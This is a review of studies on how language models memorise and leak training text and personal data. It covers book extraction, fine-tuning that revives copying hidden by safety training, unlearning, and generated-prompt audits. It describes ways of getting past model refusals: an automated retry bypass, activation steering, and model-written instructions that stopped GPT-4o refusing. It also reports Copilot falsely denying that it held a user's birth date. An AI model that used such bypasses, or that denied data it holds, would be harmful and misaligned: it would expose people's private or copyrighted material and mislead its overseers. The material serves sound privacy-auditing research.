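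Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a bypass. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers needed a bypass that automatically tries many altered versions of a request until one succeeds.

To score the results, they measured what share of a book's words the model had reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. They allowed small gaps within a passage, but discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

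| Model | Bypass used | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

Ahmed and colleagues state that the table should not be read as a ranking. They used different settings for each model, chosen to recover the most text, and mostly report the best single run. On Gemini, changing the settings made a large difference for the same book. They also did not try the bypass on Gemini or Grok, where it might have changed the outcome.

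Extraction also worked unusually well on this novel. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of which are still under copyright in the United States, but for many other combinations of model and book, the output soon diverged from the original. The models often continued with the right characters and plot in new wording, which the researchers did not count as extraction.

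Small percentages can still amount to a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that book is much longer, so this comes to about 3,700 words.

GPT-4.1's low score for *Harry Potter* is also a poor measure of how much of the book it had memorised, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from GPT-4.1 across the books they tested. They also noticed that the model could refuse a request and later fulfil an identical one. If an audit tries each prompt only once, whether it records a refusal or a leak depends partly on chance.

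In early runs, Gemini's API sometimes stopped returning text and sent back an empty reply with a link to documentation about copyrighted material. This gave the researchers rare, clear evidence that a filter had blocked the output.

To check their method, the researchers included another novel, published at the end of July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data for all four models. As expected, none of the models could continue it. They scored the same on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel from a collection that many developers have used for training, but its publication date doesn't explain that result. The models may never have memorised the novel, or the attempts may have failed to extract it.

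### From books to private records

Famous books are close to a worst case for memorisation. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised heavily. Models are also more likely to memorise repeated text, and text from a bestseller can appear in a training set many times, in pirated copies, excerpts and quotations, while a private record may appear only once. The fact that a model reproduces a bestseller therefore does not show that it has memorised private records such as medical files.

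News articles are a less extreme case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million of them, and the lawsuit has produced a great deal of evidence. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports figures from a brief that OpenAI filed in September 2026. OpenAI's side prompted its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. When it deliberately tried to extract 19 articles, it recovered an average of 2.3% of their content.

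The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and had access to some models that the public can't use. According to the same brief, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, with less than 4.4% of the text of each on average. OpenAI has an interest in presenting these numbers as small. If they are accurate, the results for bestsellers would probably greatly overstate how much could be extracted from typical web text. But 2.6% of the 10.8 million articles is about 280,000, so even a low rate could affect a great many documents.

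In another way, the book tests are too lenient to reveal much about privacy, because a phone number or home address could never meet the minimum of 100 matching words. Models may also refuse requests for personal details and for copyrighted text at quite different rates, so the fact that Gemini and Grok continued a novel doesn't show how they would respond to a request for Odile Marsh's number.

The models in these studies are also old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was gone from the Claude app by the end of November 2025, and the 2023 ChatGPT model is several generations behind. Researchers do not seem to have published comparable extraction tests on the chatbots of late 2026. The earlier results may not hold for newer models, which could have memorised more text and could also have better safeguards.

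Outside testing has become harder in at least one respect. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 provides neither token probabilities nor control over how the model picks tokens. Google's interface for Gemini gives probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

### Copied text in ordinary use

Most chatbot users are not trying to extract training data. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examined how often they get copied text anyway. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post, a movie review or a software tutorial. They searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the output.

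On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output was part of a string of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Rates were similar in two collections of real conversations with somewhat older models.

Fifty characters is only about eight words, and much of this overlap consists of stock phrases. To distinguish memorisation from coincidence, the researchers asked each model for news articles about events from before and after its training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Memorisation therefore seems to play a substantial part, but the models also produced a good deal of matching text about events too recent to be in their training data.

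People reuse stock phrases too, but for the same kinds of task, the typical human text contained no 50-character match with existing text, while the typical overlap for some models was as high as 7.5%. The main exception was movie reviews, where some people had copied whole reviews. Of 135 human reviews that overlapped almost entirely with existing text, 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site.

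Long matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' outputs contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes. Most of the longest matches included computer code. Instructing the models not to copy existing text reduced the average overlap (from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models), but they still occasionally reproduced passages of 600 to 700 characters.

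Aerni and colleagues removed refusals before calculating these rates, so the rates cover only the prompts that the models answered. Their web text also ended in March 2022, so they could not detect copies of newer text.

The lawsuit against OpenAI has produced a far lower number. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 with word-for-word copying from the publishers' articles, or about one in 830,000. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages the report mentions were 29 and 43 words.

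The two sets of figures are compatible because they measure different things. Aerni and colleagues counted short matches with any web page, in responses to writing tasks that tend to produce stock phrases. The search of ChatGPT conversations covered only copies of one group of publishers' articles, and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with those articles.

The publishers also dispute whether the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. In a July 2026 motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of those they had requested, and blacking out so much of the rest that the sample became unusable. The judge had not ruled on the motion by early September.

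Output filters also complicate the count because saved conversations may not show copied text that a filter removed before the user saw it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million outputs from before the company introduced a filter against copying books and news. In their first reports, the experts on both sides identified 68 alleged cases of copying across 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land.

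None of these counts covered personal information, and a phone number is shorter than even the 50-character minimum. Measuring how often ordinary users come across a stranger's details would require searching a very large number of real conversations, which are private. OpenAI objects to handing over the 20 million conversations on privacy grounds in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

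## The same model compared before and after safety training

When one company's chatbot leaks less than another's, an auditor can't tell whether safety training made the difference, because the two models also differ in size and training data. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it avoids this problem, because both have the same size and pretraining data. If the auditor tests both in a comparable way and only the base model reproduces a passage, the later training is the cause.

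This design measures the combined effect of all the later training, including the part that teaches the model to hold a conversation, so it can't isolate the effect of refusals. If a base model completes the seed-swap sentence with Odile Marsh's phone number and the assistant never does, the comparison also can't show whether safety training erased the number from the weights or only made the assistant unlikely to write it.

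To find out which, researchers fine-tune the assistant on other text and test this third version. If it outputs the number again although the new text didn't contain it, either the number was in the weights all along or the model guessed it. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the fine-tuning may have failed to recover a number that is still in the weights.

### Copyrighted books before and after fine-tuning

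*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tests GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 contemporary authors. All three models refuse to recite long passages from copyrighted books when a user asks directly. The researchers instead gave the models descriptions of each part of a book, then searched the replies for the author's own words. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a run of at least five words that a model had reproduced, excluding phrases already in the prompt.

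Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of a book on average, and no copied run was longer than 26 words. It responded to the requests with new prose that followed the plot, rather than refusing them. Running the unmodified models on every book was expensive, so the researchers did this only for GPT-4o. The other two models behaved the same way in preliminary tests.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on other books and repeated the test. For 30 of the test books, the fine-tuning text came from other books by the same author, and average coverage rose to 35.2%. For the remaining 51, it came from a novelist who had written none of them, and coverage averaged 48.5%. Coverage reached 85.1% for Gemini on *Sapiens*, 85.9% for GPT-4o on *Twilight*, and 91.9% for GPT-4o on *Coraline*. The longest passage copied exactly in a single reply was 467 words from *The Hunger Games*.

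Coverage depended much more on the test book than on the choice of fine-tuning author. When the researchers repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of authors, coverage of the same books changed by only about 3% on average. Books with more ratings on the review site Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (a rank correlation of 0.70), as the earlier evidence on repeated text would suggest.

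### How much of the coverage is copying

A run of five words is weak evidence of memorisation, and the models had many chances to produce one. They wrote 100 replies for each part of a book, so the researchers compared each book with generated text roughly 100 times its length.

When the fine-tuning text and the test books came from different authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in spans of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in spans of 50 words or more. Average coverage was 48.5%, so about 11% of a typical book was in copied spans of at least ten words, and less than 3% was in spans of at least 50. When the fine-tuning text came from the same author as the test books, the share in spans of five to nine words was higher, at 89.8%.

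Two books can therefore have similar coverage for very different reasons, as these results for GPT-4o show:

| Book | Coverage before fine-tuning | Coverage after | Longest copied run after | Copied runs of more than 20 words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Life of Pi* | 4.9% | 52.5% | 310 words | 281 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 words | 0 |
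| *On Beauty* | 4.7% | 25.3% | 19 words | 0 |

Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced hundreds of long passages from *Life of Pi* and none from *The Client*, although coverage of the two books differs by only about five percentage points. Spans of at least 50 words alone covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

The researchers ran two controls to see how much coverage chance could produce. Coverage averaged 0.9% when they compared books with unrelated books, and 11.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, when they compared books with text the fine-tuned models had written about unrelated books. The second figure is more useful here because it accounts for the large amount of generated text.

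The 7.36% from unmodified GPT-4o is below this chance level, so it provides no evidence of memorisation. GPT-4o matched the right book less often than the fine-tuned models matched the wrong one, probably because fine-tuning on books makes a model write more like a published author, which would produce more accidental matches. If so, part of the rise in coverage is not due to memorisation.

Even the second control may set the chance level too low. A passage about the right characters and events would probably share more short phrases with the book than a passage about an unrelated book would. A stricter control would use a novel published after the training data ended, as Ahmed and colleagues did, so that the models could write about the right plot without having seen the text.

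None of this can explain the long passages, since no model could guess hundreds of consecutive words of a novel. The fine-tuning text didn't contain the test books, so the models must have learned these passages before fine-tuning. The average coverage of 48.5% is much less informative, because it mixes clear copying with short matches that could have several causes.

In the study, 39.9% of the copied runs of more than 20 words from GPT-4o came from a different part of the book than the prompt had described. An auditor who compared each reply only with the expected passage would have missed them.

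Checking against a stand-in corpus can also miss copied text. The researchers searched for the longest copied runs in two web collections with more than 8 trillion tokens in total. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match in either collection, but only about 13% had no match when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. An auditor who required exact matches would have concluded that the model had invented most of these passages.

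### The three versions of Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI and Google don't publish the base models behind GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results for those models cover only the assistant before and after fine-tuning. Meta has published both the base model and the assistant for Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could test all three versions on a smaller set of books.

The base model covered up to 92.0% of a book and copied as many as 2,680 words in a row. The assistant covered between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After fine-tuning, the assistant's coverage rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

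The lower end of the assistant's range is about chance, while 24.5% is well above it. Safety training therefore seems to have suppressed most of the copying, but not quite all. Fine-tuning then restored most of the copying, which could not have happened if safety training had erased the books from the model.

Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the researchers fine-tuned the model only on English text. The rise is therefore less likely to have come from imitating the fine-tuning author's phrasing, since English phrases would not match a French book.

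Coverage did not return to the base model's highest level. The model may have lost some text during safety training, or the fine-tuning may have only partly restored the base model's behaviour. Recovery was much weaker when Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The two studies used different fine-tuning text and measures, so the difference in recovery may not be due to the models.

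*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* concludes that safety training hides memorised text rather than removing it. The Llama comparison is strong evidence of this for well-known books. The gap between ChatGPT and its sibling model on known memorised passages (3.5% against 75%) is also consistent with this conclusion. But later training might more easily erase a private record that appeared only once in the training data.

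### Recalled text or new guesses

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an auditor has to consider whether apparent memorization came from the fine-tuning itself. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, the researchers repeated the experiment with two other kinds of fine-tuning text. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led to about as much copying as the modern novelist's books had. Machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and led to almost no long runs of copied text.

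The researchers think fine-tuning on Woolf's novels worked because the novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data, so training on them again revived the model's recall of other pretraining text. The machine-written stories were not in that data, but they also differ from published novels in style, and the researchers tested only one book this way. The control shows that fine-tuning on arbitrary text isn't enough, but it doesn't establish why some text works.

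Guessing is a bigger problem with personal information. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models supplied the right name when given the preceding text from private German hospital records. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 51 names right before any training on these records and 40 after fine-tuning on them. The first 51 can't have come from memory of the records, so the model presumably used clues in the preceding text or guessed common names.

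To separate memory from guessing, a study needs a second model that never saw the records. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a control. For the other model, they trained GPT-2 Medium, a small, old OpenAI model, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive. They then trained it on unrelated encyclopedia text, which lowered its recall until it gave the right address for 42 of 100 test names.

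Next, they fine-tuned the model again, using no real private records, and it gave 63 of the 100 addresses. They applied the same weight changes to another copy of GPT-2 Medium, which had the same earlier training except that it had never seen the 100 test addresses. That model gave 13 correct addresses both before and after the change.

Subtracting the second model's gain from the first model's gain leaves the part that depended on having seen the records:

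(63 − 42) − (13 − 13) = 21 percentage points

The 13 correct answers from the second model must be guesses. Guessing was possible because the researchers had worked out each person's name from the email address, so "Odile Marsh" would go with an address beginning "odile.marsh". Without the control, a reader might have taken all 63 answers as evidence of memory. With 100 test names, each percentage has a sampling error of about 10 points either way, so a gain of 21 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

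The control is good but imperfect, because Li and colleagues worked out the weight changes using the model that had seen the addresses, and the same changes may work less well on another model. They could have tested this by running the whole procedure separately on the second model.

Some of the fine-tuning examples in the main experiment contained correct answers because the model itself had produced them. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version with different people and none of the 100 true addresses. Recall still rose from 42% to 57.3%, and a larger GPT-2 model showed a similar gain.

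The main method raised recall by 6 to 21 points across six models. These results show that a model can fail to output a private detail, then output it after training on data that did not contain it. They are less direct evidence about refusals, because unrelated training, not safety training, had lowered recall.

In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) suppressed privacy refusals in three small open models, which then produced some true personal facts about public figures. The study covered only one attribute and relied mostly on machine grading.

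### When later training may really remove text

Any further training can overwrite what a model has learned, as happened to the early passages in the *Hubble* models. Safety training is usually much shorter than pretraining, but it could still erase text the model learned only weakly.

Li and colleagues found a case that looks like real forgetting. They paired invented names with random 12-character email usernames, so the addresses couldn't be guessed from the names. The model learned 95% of the test pairs but recalled only 1% after training on unrelated text. The fine-tuning that had worked well on the Enron addresses recovered none of the rest.

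This case may be the better guide to many private details, such as Odile Marsh's phone number, which has no more connection with her name than a random string does. If the result holds more widely, such details could be easier to lose and harder to recover than email addresses that follow a pattern.

A failed recovery doesn't prove that the information is gone. An earlier version of the experiment tested real addresses from outside Enron. Fine-tuning without real records raised recall only from 46.0% to 46.7%, while fine-tuning on other people's real names and addresses raised it to 80.7%. An auditor who tried only the weaker method would have concluded that there was nothing more to recover. Some of the larger gain may come from better guessing, though, because the real pairs could have taught the model how people form their addresses.

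Preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, is the part of safety training most likely to target personal information. Szep and colleagues used pairs of texts in which the better one had its personal details masked, and tested the method on models that had learned names during fine-tuning. They compared it with unlearning (further training meant to make a model forget chosen data), differential privacy, and a method that discouraged memorisation during fine-tuning.

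Preference tuning and unlearning gave the best protection when an attacker could sample 32 replies for each prompt. This test is harder than one with a single reply, so the result suggests that both methods changed more than the model's most likely answer. Differential privacy did better on some other measures. On hospital discharge summaries, it led to over 60% fewer names from the data appearing anywhere in the output.

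It is less clear that these methods removed the names. The preference tuning included a standing instruction to withhold personal information, which resembles training a model to refuse. In the unlearning experiments, the researchers tested different names from the ones they had trained the model to forget, so the model can't have forgotten the tested names one by one. It may have learned to avoid writing names in general, and later fine-tuning might undo that.

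The models in these tests had also learned the personal data during fine-tuning, often over many passes through a small set of records. Safety training might have a different effect on names that a model learned from a huge pretraining corpus.

### Deliberate unlearning

Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. Retraining from scratch without the data meets this standard by definition, but it takes far too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. Researchers therefore retrain small models and use them to judge methods that need less compute.

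*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) shows why such a reference matters. One of its measures is how closely a model's output overlaps with the true text, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the text to be forgotten, the original model scored 88.8 and the retrained model scored 39.8. The retrained model had never seen that text, so successful forgetting should produce a score of about 40, and a score of zero would be suspicious.

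A simple unlearning method, which runs the usual training step in reverse on the unwanted text, reduced the overlap for that text from 88.8 to 56.3. It also reduced the overlap for text the model was supposed to keep, from 95.5 to 49.2. With the largest amount of text to forget, the scores fell to 26.4 for the unwanted text and 11.4 for the text to keep. Because 26.4 is lower than the retrained model's 40.2, an auditor who looked only at the unwanted text might think the method had worked very well, when it had badly damaged the model.

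Newer methods do less damage. In the smallest test, one version of a method called LLM Beliefs lowered the score on the unwanted text to 58.3, close to the simple method's result, and kept the score on the rest at 79.2. In the largest test, the scores were 37.8 and 75.8. The retrained model had a similar score on the unwanted text but a much higher one, 88.9, on the rest.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model no longer gives a fact directly, the fact can often still be recovered by reasoning from related knowledge. For instance, a model might forget that Odile Marsh runs the seed swap but still know that the club secretary runs it and that Marsh is the secretary. The researchers got deeper forgetting by also removing some of the supporting facts, so the model loses more than the original request covered.

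Researchers from Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That is the highest result, so typical recovery may be much lower. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often a model that had never learned the facts would get them right. In the Enron experiment, such a model still gave 13% of the addresses.

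Another test is how quickly a model relearns a text. If traces of the text remain in the weights, the model should learn it faster than a model that never saw it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used several methods to make a Llama 2 model forget a set of text, then fine-tuned it on the same text. With three common methods, the model quickly relearned the text. This alone proves little, because the fine-tuning supplied the answers. But a model retrained without the text learned it more slowly than all the unlearned models, which suggests that unlearning had left traces of the text in the weights.

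Li and colleagues report the clearest result in favour of unlearning. They applied two strengths of negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from the answers it should forget. They then tried the same kind of fine-tuning that had raised recall from 42% to 63% after unrelated training. Recall went from 71.0% to 71.3% after the milder unlearning and stayed at 32.0% after the stronger version.

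So the unlearned model resisted a recovery method that had worked when the loss of recall came from unrelated training. However, the researchers tested only one model and one recovery method, and fine-tuning on real records might have recovered more. The stronger unlearning was also incomplete, since the model still gave 32 of the 100 addresses, compared with 13 for the model that had never seen them. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that unlearning results are hard to judge more generally because researchers often evaluate methods on different models and data and with different measures.

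## Audits that use test prompts written by another model

In most of the tests so far, researchers prompted a model with the opening of a known text or with requests they had written themselves. But users phrase requests in far more ways than a research team can write down. A model that fails to complete the seed-swap sentence might still give Odile Marsh's number when someone asks how to join a gardening club. To test a wider range of requests, some auditors have a second language model write the prompts, which are called generated test cases.

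### The loop and its weak points

One model writes a large number of questions, and the audited model answers them. A checker flags replies that may contain a leak. The checker can be a pattern search, such as one for anything shaped like a phone number, or another language model. People then read a sample of the replies to see whether the checker was right. This kind of audit goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that mainly looked for offensive replies but also tested for leaks.

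A model that writes test questions will write more about some topics than others, so even half a million questions may include very few about the subject that would produce a leak. Training the model to write more successful questions can narrow the range further. When Perez and colleagues trained a model to elicit offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. The 40% figure measures how well the question writer exploited one weakness, not how often ordinary users would get such a reply.

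Because leaks are rare, a checker's false alarms could easily outnumber them. A checker that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would raise about 5,000 false alarms in half a million replies. People therefore need to read the flagged replies before counting them as leaks, and they also need to read some of the replies that the checker passed. If they read 1,000 of those at random and find no leaks, then by the rule of three, the rate of missed leaks could still be up to about 0.3%, or 1,500 in half a million replies.

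Human readers can't tell whether a phone number is real just by reading it, so they need the training data or some other record to compare it with.

### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind base model with 280 billion parameters. A written introduction placed before each conversation made the model act as a chatbot. Gopher had no safety training, so the study shows what generated questions can reveal when refusals do little to block them.

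The researchers asked the chatbot 500,000 generated questions and counted a reply as a leak if 13 consecutive words of it matched the training data. They found 1,709 leaks, about 0.34% of replies. In 106 of these, the question had asked for a quotation. The chatbot put the copied text in quotation marks in 393 cases, but in others it presented the text as its own. For example, when asked about influential books, it copied a list of favourites from someone's blog.

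The questions were general conversation starters, and questions designed to elicit training data might have produced more matches. However, 13 words is only about 17 to 26 tokens, well short of the 50 tokens in the usual test, so some matches may be stock phrases. Others were famous lines, including part of an Emily Dickinson poem, which are memorised text but not private information.

In 821 of the 1,709 cases, the 13 words appeared exactly once in the training data. Perez and colleagues take this as a sign that any training text could leak. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because a passage that appears word for word only once may have near copies elsewhere in the data.

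For contact details, they generated 100,000 questions asking for phone numbers, then repeated the test for other kinds of personal information:

| Type of detail | Replies containing one | Distinct details | Also in the training data | In the training data exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone numbers | 3,206 | 2,790 | 479 | 72 |
| Email addresses | 11,683 | 5,696 | 749 | 130 |
| US Social Security numbers | 1,006 | 825 | 32 | Not given |

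A check based only on format would have counted 3,206 phone numbers as leaks. Only 17% of the distinct numbers were in the training data, and about 200 of those belonged to public helplines. The 72 numbers that appeared once are more troubling because they included real people's mobile numbers. Of the 32 Social Security numbers, 31 were apparently fake, such as 123-45-6789, and one may have been real.

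The chatbot can reveal a real phone number without identifying its owner. It almost always gave the rarer numbers in the wrong context, often as its own. If it gave Odile Marsh's number, 555-0142, that way, strangers might call her, but they wouldn't learn her name from the reply. In one case, the chatbot said it was unsure whether the question was appropriate, then gave a hospital's number as its own. A method that counts refusals by their opening words could have recorded that reply as a refusal.

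The questions about home addresses produced only one match, which was apparently invented, and Perez and colleagues conclude that the risk for addresses is low. That conclusion depends on the checker, which recognised only addresses in an expected format.

### Instructions aimed at known passages

In *Alpaca against Vicuna*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) used one model to test whether another had memorised particular passages, which a large set of general questions can't show. They gave the first model passages from the training data and had it write instructions that might lead the second to reproduce them. They scored instructions higher for bringing the reply closer to the passage and lower for revealing the passage. The first model then improved on the best instructions.

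They measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. This suits long passages better than personal details. If the true text is "ring Odile Marsh on 555-0142" and the model writes "ring Odile Marsh on 555-0199", four of the five words match, but the phone number, the only private part, is wrong.

In several open models trained to follow instructions, the generated prompts produced 23.7% more overlap on average than the standard method, which prompts a model with the true text that precedes the passage. On books, Llama, a base model, scored 0.208 when prompted with true text. Alpaca, an assistant made from Llama, scored 0.131 with true text but 0.221 with generated instructions. An auditor who used only true text would conclude that the extra training had made the model more private.

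Kassem and colleagues warn against concluding that the assistants had memorised more than the base models. They tested the base models only with true text and other methods, so better prompting might have raised the base models' scores too.

Good instructions also describe the passage, so a model can write something similar without having memorised it. When the researchers tested this, the average overlap score was 23.3 out of 100 for books in the training data and 16.7 for books that were not. Most of the overlap can therefore be explained without memorisation. The best evidence of memorisation is the 6.6-point gap, though even that could partly reflect other differences between the books.

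Another worry is that the writing model had seen the whole passage, including the part the audited model was supposed to supply. When the researchers showed the writing model only the opening, the scores stayed about the same for most kinds of text. The method still needs some of the training text, so Kassem and colleagues describe it mainly as a tool for auditors. Automatic prompt writing can also help people who want the training data for themselves.

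One test of refusals used 300 passages from the Harry Potter books, with GPT-4o judging which replies were refusals, including its own. When asked to continue the true text, GPT-4 refused 13.65% of the time and GPT-4o 26.19%. When given instructions written by another model, neither refused. A refusal rate therefore depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model, and an auditor who reports one should say how the prompts were made. An answer also doesn't necessarily leak the text. On other books and on news articles, GPT-4o's replies had only about 25% overlap with the true text.

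Another test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's output overlapped with the original text by 10.2% when the prompts were true text and by 23.6% when they were generated instructions. This suggests that the model retained some of the text, but the test had no comparable model that had never seen the books. Since the overlap for unfamiliar books was 16.7% in the other experiment, guessing could account for a good part of the 23.6%.

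The 2024 preprint of the study contains the result closest to a privacy audit. Kassem and colleagues searched 9,000 training passages for personal information and checked whether the models' replies contained the same details. Generated instructions recovered 10.28% of these details, compared with 4.23% for prompts taken from the original text. But the researchers counted web addresses and postcodes as personal information, and the preprint doesn't break the total down by type, so it is unclear how many of the recovered details were private.

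### Six kinds of reply

All these numbers depend on what an auditor counts as a leak. For a question about Odile Marsh, a reply could be any of the following:

| Kind of reply | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| True leak | The model gives 555-0142 | The number is in the training data, and a model that never saw it can't produce it |
| Invented detail | The model gives a different number | Neither the training data nor any other record links that number to her |
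| Public fact | The model gives a national helpline | Many public pages list the number |
| Guess from context | The model builds an email address from her name | A model that never saw the address gives it too |
| Refusal | The model says it can't share private numbers | The reply contains no part of the number |
| Ignorance | The model says it doesn't know her | Other prompts, and tests with more access, don't produce the number either |

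The categories can overlap. A helpline number may be both memorised and public, and an invented number may belong to someone else, who then gets the calls. A true leak also need not repeat the training text word for word. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value that the model has learned well enough to reproduce. By that definition, the auditor should look for the link between Odile Marsh and her number, however the model phrases it.

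### Guesses that look like memories

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are guesses. They tested three open base models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. For each one, they measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

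Suppose a prompt includes the gardening club's fax number, 555-0143. Its first six digits match those of Odile Marsh's seven-digit phone number, so the overlap is 6/7, or 0.86. A model could get the phone number right just by changing the last digit.

Most of the correct answers came from cases with high overlap. In the largest model, the phone numbers it got right had an average overlap of 0.85, compared with 0.18 for those it got wrong. When the researchers kept only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the share of correct answers fell almost to zero in every language. With enough overlap, the models also correctly produced details that were not in their training data.

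This is a good reason to doubt any audit that doesn't control for guessing. But a low-overlap rule can also exclude addresses the model memorised, since a memorised address may match its owner's name. The models were also fairly small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. Zhang and Mireshghallah excluded guessable addresses from their Enron test as well, and DeepSeek-V3.1 still revealed 15.5% of the rest, though the Enron emails are unusually well known.

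Luo and colleagues also asked the models for phone numbers without naming anyone. Only 0.28% of the largest model's answers, or 2,074, matched real numbers in the data. They consider this rate negligible, but a low rate can still mean many real numbers when a model produces hundreds of thousands of answers. Some of the matches may be business numbers or coincidences.

Guessing is harder to rule out for traits such as eye colour. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what eight models connect with a person's name. Their method compares the true value of a trait with plausible alternatives, and compares the result for the named person with that for an unnamed one. As a control, they tested famous and invented people, and all eight models showed much stronger associations for the famous ones.

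They then had 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o produced for their own names. It was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 traits, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. A name often reveals a person's likely gender and language, so GPT-4o could guess these without knowing anything about the individual. Staufer and Morehouse point out that it also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes, which are much rarer worldwide than brown. But blue eyes are common in parts of Europe, and a name can suggest where someone's family comes from. Real people with similar names and almost no presence online would be a better control than invented people, whose "true" values would be arbitrary.

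### When a model says it doesn't know

Refusal and ignorance are easy to confuse. An assistant that says "I don't have that information" may never have had it, may have failed to find it, or may have learned to reply this way to personal questions.

*FORGETMENOT*, the November 2026 study of commercial agents, tests what an assistant remembers about its own user, not what a model memorised from its training data. The researchers created two fictional users with 83 unusual personal details each, mentioned these details in conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and then tried to retrieve them.

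Non-disclosure rose from 69.5% to 85.8% only when the researchers deleted the saved memories as well as the chat history. When they deleted the chat history alone, it was 68.4%.

The rise in non-disclosure does not necessarily mean that the assistant refuses more often. Suppose an assistant discloses 30 of 100 details and withholds the other 70. The user then deletes the memory, which removes 16 of the 30. The assistant now discloses 14 and fails to disclose 86. Non-disclosure has risen by 16 percentage points, although the assistant is no more likely to refuse than before.

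Deletion didn't remove everything in the real study. In one version of the test, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in reply to 26.7% of direct questions after full deletion. The 85.8% therefore includes both refusals and cases where ChatGPT no longer had the detail, and the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

The study's labels help somewhat, since they distinguish replies that reveal the detail, give a false value, or admit the detail is stored but don't reveal it. Another label marks explicit refusals for privacy, safety or policy reasons. Gemini refused this way most often, 27.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Replika. Gemini failed to disclose the detail at least 63% of the time in every setting, so most of its non-disclosures were not explicit refusals.

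A model's denial that it has a piece of information can also be false. In one example, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly, but disclosed it in reply to a different kind of prompt. An auditor who believed the denial would have put it in the wrong row of the table.

### Grading replies and checking the checker

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026), a system for auditing replies to attempted bypasses, grades refusal and harm separately. It labels a reply as refused, partially refused, not refused or not applicable, then rates its severity from none to critical. Separate grades help identify replies that apologise and then give hints, which could be rated safe on a single scale. However, none of the four refusal labels fits a reply from a model that doesn't know the answer. Severity ratings also need to be checked against real records, because an invented Social Security number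 can look as serious as a real one.

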